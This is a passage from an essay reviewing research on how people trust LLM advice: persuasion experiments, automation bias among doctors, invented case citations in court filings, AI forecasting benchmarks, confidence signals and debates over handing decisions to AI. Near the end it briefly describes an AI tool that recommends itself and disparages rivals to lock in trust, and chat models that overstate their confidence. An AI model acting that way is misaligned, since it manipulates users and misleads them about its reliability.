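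It's less surprising that people learned nothing without feedback, because good and bad assistants alike agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. This removed the easiest clue, so people could tell the assistants apart only by the quality of their arguments. In the second experiment, when an assistant disagreed with people in the first four conversations, the good one persuaded them 83% of the time and the bad one 53%. Yet by the fifth question both were equally persuasive. People seem to have resisted some of the false claims without concluding that the assistant was unreliable, perhaps because nobody had confirmed their suspicions.

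The third experiment by Jones and colleagues only partly fits their conclusion that trust in LLMs starts high and is "lost rather than gained". Feedback cut the bad assistant's success from 48% to 21%, but raised the good assistant's from 38% to 67%. When people have a strong opinion of their own, an assistant can apparently earn extra trust by turning out to be right.

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes catch an LLM making things up. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries about how this affected their trust. Of those who used LLMs, 49% said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% that they trusted LLMs slightly less and 31% much less. Unchanged trust may be reasonable, since someone who already expected occasional errors learns little from one more. About 11% said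 they adjusted their trust to the stakes. These are all self-reports, which may not match behaviour, since Jones and colleagues' participants followed an assistant that they themselves rated as unreliable.

### The human advisers were strangers

In the fourth experiment, some people got advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. Both figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. On the fifth question, where the adviser always disagreed, 90% followed an LLM that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, so their record made little difference.

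These human advisers were non-experts from the same online pool as the people they advised. The researchers assigned them a side at random, so about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the LLM. Even when they argued for the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". When GPT-5 argued for the right answer, it made false statements in only about 5% of conversations.

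So people had good reason to discount a human adviser who had been right but gave bad reasons. The experiment shows that people find an LLM more persuasive than a stranger who knows no more than they do. It doesn't show that they would follow an LLM over a physicist, and in the German sunscreen experiment people trusted a scientist slightly more than a chatbot.

### Saying "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues' participants all had to choose an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some people could ask an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, for help, but the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong.

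In one of the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with access to it. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Some people with AI must therefore have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it.

The last three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Some people earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much like an AI summary above search results.

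| Experiment | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Rule explained once | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Reminder at every question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
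| AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They asked the AI for help less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders) and got more answers right. But the paid group in that experiment got only 16% of the questions right and declined 8%, which leaves about 76% wrong. At those rates, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it and nothing for someone who declined every question.

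The main limit on these results is the choice of model. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone who consulted one of those models might have been sensible to answer rather than say "I don't know". The experiments show what happens when people unknowingly get bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

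### Cognitive surrender, and what payment changes

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

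In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Their overall confidence was about 12 points higher than that of people without AI. They consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because people got 54% of the puzzles wrong without help, and many of them would presumably have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure. Adopting an answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to scrutinise it, because the AI gave a short explanation each time, and some people may have thought about it and found it convincing.

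In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. When they consulted the AI, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because everyone in this group got both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

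In Marcoccia and colleagues' last two experiments, payment raised accuracy only among people with AI. In Shaw and Nave's study, payment and feedback also raised it when people worked alone, from 42% to 64%. The results probably differ because the studies asked different kinds of questions. People can solve Shaw and Nave's puzzles by thinking harder, but effort won't help them recall a detail they never noticed in a film, such as the colour of a uniform. For the film questions, payment could help mainly by making people rely less on bad advice from the AI.

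### Doctors with wrong advice

In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of the original questions right but were no harder to talk out of their answers. Students who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so these results are weak evidence about professionals.

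*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91%.

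These averages seem to cover all six cases. If so, and if the doctors did as well as the comparison group on the three unaltered cases, they named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the altered ones. The training evidently didn't make them immune to flawed advice. But both groups had ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the trial whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have with no advice.

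*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

Experience also helped radiologists a lot, but it did not fully protect them from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the system a good record, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell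 from 82% to 46%. The system was imaginary and gave only a category, so the result is evidence about trust in AI suggestions generally, not about trust in LLMs' arguments.

Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with an LLM scored 76% on written cases and those without one scored 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access to it gained very little from a tool that was much better at diagnosing these written cases.

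The benefit of AI advice seems to depend on how much the doctor already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM made less experienced doctors more accurate but didn't help specialists, and much of the gain disappeared when the lists were biased. The doctors who gain most from good advice may therefore also be hurt most by bad advice.

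Most of these studies used written cases or simulations, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments and those of doctors who didn't, which they take as evidence that doctors weren't copying the assessments. That is encouraging, but the notes would also look alike if doctors ignored the chatbot or if it mostly agreed with what they already thought.

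### Lawyers with invented cases

Knowing the law doesn't protect lawyers from AI errors if they don't check the output. Invented cases should be easy to catch, because anyone with access to legal records can look up whether a case exists, but some lawyers file invented material anyway. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports on a lawyer whose filing contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

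Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about such filings. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By April 2026 it had more than 1,300, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. Vaquill reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

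These counts can't show how often AI misleads lawyers. Charlotin includes a case only if a court discussed the problem and, with some exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed, or how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. The 2,184 cases would be 1% of 218,400 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.01% of 21.8 million. The database also includes parties without lawyers.

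The growth is just as hard to interpret. The count roughly tripled in less than ten months, but that could also have happened if lawyers used AI three times as much without becoming more careless, or if judges started looking harder. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. These measures haven't solved it, but nobody can tell whether they have reduced it without knowing how many filings were prepared with AI.

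### Knowing how good one is

Knowing how well one knows a subject may matter more for using advice than knowing the subject itself. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each one was to be over 21. Some participants saw an AI system's estimate for half of the 160 photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

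To use that information well, participants had to know how good they were themselves. Those who overestimated their ability would override the AI too often, and those who underestimated it would defer too much. The researchers measured ability and calibration on photographs that participants judged without AI help. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 20% more from the AI.

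People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most from the AI. But people who were bad at it also tended to judge their own ability less accurately, so many of those who most needed the AI used it poorly. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone knew their own ability, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it did. But the researchers couldn't assign people to judge themselves accurately, and those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

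Participants got no feedback in this experiment, so the well-calibrated ones had not learned during it when to trust the AI. Feedback on people's own answers might therefore help even before they see any advice.

### Telling sensible reliance from overreliance

Planting errors can easily make trust look foolish, because even people who sensibly follow a usually accurate system will accept some of those errors. Shaw and Nave partly agree. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is statistically superior.

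Their own results support this more than the word "surrender" suggests. In their first experiment, people solved about 51% of the puzzles with an assistant that was right half the time, while people without AI solved 46%. If people behaved the same way with better and worse assistants, an assistant would help them if it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles, and they would solve about 69% with one that was right 95% of the time.

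Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and whether it was reasonable to follow the advice depends on what they could have known. Nobody told them which model they were using or how well it did on such questions, and many had presumably had good answers from other chatbots. Better evidence that they weren't delegating sensibly is that payment made people consult the AI less, which would be odd if they had all thought it more reliable than their own memory.

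Counting the AI errors that users accept can't settle whether their trust is misplaced. Suppose an assistant answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, a user working alone would answer 60 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Only the assistant will be right on 36 questions, and only the user will be right on six. The table compares four ways of handling these disagreements.

| What the user does | Right suggestions rejected | Right answers given up for wrong suggestions | Total right |
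|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every suggestion | 0 | 6 | 90 |
| Rejects half of the suggestions they disagree with | 18 | 3 | 75 |
| Rejects 4 of the 6 wrong ones and 6 of the 36 right ones | 6 | 2 | 88 |
| Rejects 4 of the 6 wrong ones and 2 of the 36 right ones | 2 | 2 | 92 |

If a study planted only wrong suggestions, the first user would rank last of the four, despite coming second overall. The third user is fairly good at spotting errors but would still do better by always following the assistant. To tell overreliance from sensible reliance, researchers need to record people's own answers before showing them any advice, include right advice as well as wrong, and count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. They also need to give people a way to learn how reliable the assistant is, as Jones and colleagues did with feedback.

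Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, did most of this in two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 3.9% of the time and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time, so these experts lost more by doubting the AI than by trusting it. The share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% as they gained practice. They were most stubborn when one AI teammate agreed with their own wrong answer, missing the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

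On other questions the AI could answer for the whole team without asking, and an early wrong answer lost the team points. Players could mute an AI teammate they no longer trusted. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on. But they usually muted it too late, after it may already have lost them points, even though they had expertise, quick feedback and a match to win.

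## How AI systems could earn deference by accuracy

The trivia players who muted an AI teammate had watched it lose points. Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for forecasting and decision analysis, wants people to judge AI systems by their results on a much larger scale. In 2025 he proposed developing "AI intellectuals", systems that would analyse the big strategic questions people now take to commentators, executives and researchers. People would trust these systems for their test results rather than their authority or charisma.

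Gooen thinks AI systems have an advantage here because they can take tests that he expects most prominent people to refuse. When a commenter objected that strategic judgment is hard to test, he replied that this is just as good a reason to doubt human thinkers. He expected even the best AI systems to get mostly mediocre results as tests improved.

This fits the asymmetric-loss argument about hospital doctors. A model has no rank to protect, and although the company that sells it does, anyone who pays for access can test the model without the company's permission. Patients can't test a surgeon that way. A model can also build a record quickly. Tetlock suggested about fifty questions a year for a human forecaster, while AI systems in one recent tournament were given 297 questions in about four months. But companies replace their models so often that a record may describe a system nobody uses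 any more.

Gooen's proposal mainly addresses what would deserve trust, since he doesn't expect accuracy to earn people's trust quickly. Forecasting methods that beat most pundits are still niche, and he suspects that if they became 50% more accurate, many people would take a long time to notice.

### Forecasting without leaked answers

A good forecasting score means little without a comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?" Researchers therefore compare AI systems with expert forecasters on the same questions.

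They also have to make sure the AI hasn't seen the answers. If a company tests a new model on last year's elections, the model may have read the results in its training text, or may find an article from after the election when it searches the web. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cites a test in which models told to pretend they didn't know the answers still showed a 52% gap in their Brier scores.

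*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measured how much such leaks can matter by comparing matching models on 988 forecasting questions after exposing one of them to documents that stated the outcomes. With no such documents, the models did equally well. The exposed model's advantage grew steadily with the number of documents, reaching 0.063 on the Brier score at 64 per question. That is larger than the 0.02 gap between the best LLM and superforecasters in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. A leak could therefore make a mediocre system look better than the best human forecasters.

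The simplest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI notes that this removes the risk that the answers are in the training text. But researchers have to wait for the outcomes, and they can use each question only once. Metaculus runs regular tournaments between people and AI systems, or "bots". Because forecasters could copy one another, it hides its expert forecasters' answers from the bots. It also picks its team of the ten best bots using questions that the experts don't answer, so that a bot can't join the team by getting lucky on the questions that decide the match.

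The most recent results are in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against a team of ten Metaculus professionals. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
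| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a bot would score roughly −20 if it gave the true outcome a 49% chance when the professionals gave it 60%, and −0.26 if it gave 59.8%. The bots have therefore almost caught up as a team, though professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

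In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), although he works with an AI forecasting company.

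### Objections to the forecasting records

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would do on newer questions. Those superforecasters also worked largely alone, though they normally do better in teams, and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026. Metaculus's tournaments largely avoid this problem because the professionals answer the same new questions as the bots each season.

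Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy prediction markets. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from forecasting platforms and gives participants the current market price for those questions. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus compared the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August with the prices they were given. 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest.

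Copying a good market is sensible, and someone who can't find the market price would do well to follow an AI system that can. But someone who already has the price learns little from a system that copies it. Dominus set a strict standard to allow for the number of forecasters tested, so a system with a small real advantage could have failed to meet it. The superforecasters did no better in the same analysis.

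Ordinary users don't use these systems, so someone who asks a chatbot about the next election can't assume that its answer is as good as Cassi AI's. The best bots search several news sources, combine forecasts from several models and adjust the result. Metaculus built simpler bots by giving a single model a standard prompt and a news summary, and none of them reached the top ten in spring 2026. In the summer, Metaculus found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best.

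### Questions that never resolve

The questions in these tests also resolve quickly. All the outcomes in Metaculus's spring tournament were known by the end of May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons. *Programming Prescience* (2026), which studies how people build forecasting bots, lists two main pitfalls in judging AI forecasters, leaked answers and the difficulty of extrapolating from test results to real forecasting.

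This matters for Gooen's proposal because many strategic questions never resolve. A government asking whether it should have signed a treaty, for example, can see what happened after it signed but not what would have happened if it had refused. Even when questions eventually resolve, a short-term record may be a poor guide, as it was to estimates of catastrophic risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

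Gooen answers that human thinkers face the same difficulty, and that AI systems have already become good at parts of programming that are hard to verify. The comparison with humans is fair, but it shows only that the AI deserves no less trust than a columnist whose accuracy nobody has measured, not that it has earned more.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article about AI tools that help people work out what is true, makes a similar distinction. The research organisation expects good forecasting tools to win users fairly easily, since they can build impressive public track records. It is more worried about conceptual research, where it's hard to tell an explanation that clarifies a problem from one that merely satisfies the reader. If developers train a system to give answers that people find helpful, Goodhart's law suggests that the system may become more persuasive without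 becoming more accurate.

### Work that readers can check

If a computer can check a proof, readers don't need to trust the person who wrote it. Mathematicians can have proofs checked this way in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions and proofs. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules and from what has already been proved. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean eases a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which exists because no researcher can personally verify every result. With Lean, mathematicians can come closer than Boyle and his colleagues did to following the Royal Society's motto, "on no man's word".

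On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The Xena Project, which promotes the proof language Lean, reported in November that about 45% came with Lean code that a computer could check. For those roughly 325 manuscripts, it doesn't matter that the author was an AI system or how sure it sounded. Readers still need to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the paper's claim, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof themselves.

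The other manuscripts, nearly 400, needed human readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after the release because of errors. Those three are 0.4% of the 722, but that can't be taken as the error rate because it counts only mistakes found within a day. Readers also can't assume that the unchecked proofs are as reliable as the checked ones, because the easier results may have been easier to write in Lean.

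A program can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't confirm most advice, such as a recommendation that a patient have an operation or a forecast that a war will end by spring. Many answers can be only partly checked this easily. A lawyer can quickly find out whether a case exists, for example, but has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument. An AI system can make checking easier by pointing to the exact passage it relies on. The user still has to judge whether the passage is trustworthy and whether the system has left out something important.

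### Showing users when to doubt an answer

When users can't check an answer, a system can indicate how much to doubt it. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested such warnings with 404 people, who answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

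Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied a wider range of signals. They first interviewed eight chatbot users, all under 30. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "85%" would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so a label meant as a warning would make her less likely to check it herself.

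In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, about 95% said they checked answers some of the time. They most often looked for more information online or read the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common checks, and it may be an unreliable one, since chat models tend to overstate their confidence in their answers.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a confidence label, a percentage, icons showing sources, or icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. These signals showed high or low confidence regardless of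 whether the answer was right.

People shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. People also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The arbitrary confidence label therefore affected ratings as much as the answer's correctness did, though neither had much effect.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by about half a point on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong, and the type of signal no longer mattered. Trust also fell further on average among people who had seen high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer cautious signals because people punish confident mistakes. This matches what Tenney and colleagues found with courtroom witnesses. However, trust may have fallen further among people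 shown high confidence partly because it started higher.

The experiment is probably weak evidence about how useful accurate signals would be, because its signals were unrelated to the truth, nobody could click on the sources, and participants had no decision to make. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence. But even accurate signals can have drawbacks. Warren and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

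Companies may also hesitate to add such signals because a chatbot that admits doubt could lose users to one that sounds sure. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that a chatbot could avoid this by giving a probability instead of saying "I'm not sure". The interviews with chatbot users suggest that it would then need to explain what the probability refers to.

### How far to hand over decisions

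If AI systems earn trust, people will have to decide how much to let them do. Leaders of AI companies argued about this publicly in November 2026. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported keeping humans in charge, but did not name Anthropic.

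Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

All three leaders say in public that people should keep control. They run competing companies, so each has a reason to sound responsible and to let a rival look reckless. They disagree less with each other than with the view that Axios attributed to some Anthropic employees.

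Gooen makes an argument that would support part of that view. People already rely on electrical engineers without feeling that they have lost control of their computers, and he thinks they could come to rely on AI for governance in a similar way. He suggests moving gradually, perhaps by first building a system about twice as good as the best human thinkers and then using it to help decide what to do next.

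One weakness of the comparison with engineers is that people may argue for decades about whether a law worked, while a buyer can tell whether a refrigerator keeps food cold. Governing also involves choosing goals, so even if an AI system could predict the effects of a tax better than any official, its predictions wouldn't settle who ought to pay it. Dorst and colleagues' idea of giving an expert power of attorney assumes that people keep their own goals, so a good forecasting record alone can't justify letting a system choose them.

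Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task reflects this difference, but the distinction is less clear when many people delegate the same task. If every hospital followed one system's advice on which patients to treat first, that system would in effect set health policy, even though each hospital had delegated only a task.

It also matters whether people could take the power back. Forethought warns of "trust lock-in", in which people adopt a tool because they trust it, and others trust it because so many people have adopted it. An early, mediocre tool could become hard to displace even after better ones appear, especially if it recommends itself and talks down its rivals. Something similar may have happened among the Tsimane, who kept respecting good hunters as hunting became less useful. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (2025), Gooen raises the related worry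 that AI could help people defend false beliefs indefinitely.

The feedback experiments give some reason for optimism, because people relied much less on an assistant after seeing it fail. But an assistant that is slightly worse than its rivals may never fail so visibly, and on many questions nobody will find out if it was wrong.

Forethought recommends making it easy for outsiders to inspect how these tools work and to measure how they behave. It doesn't advise holding back early tools, because some tool will be first anyway, and if people who worry about lock-in hold back, those who don't might build it. A tool's past record can't show when it has stopped deserving trust, so outsiders would have to keep testing it, as Metaculus does with forecasting bots.
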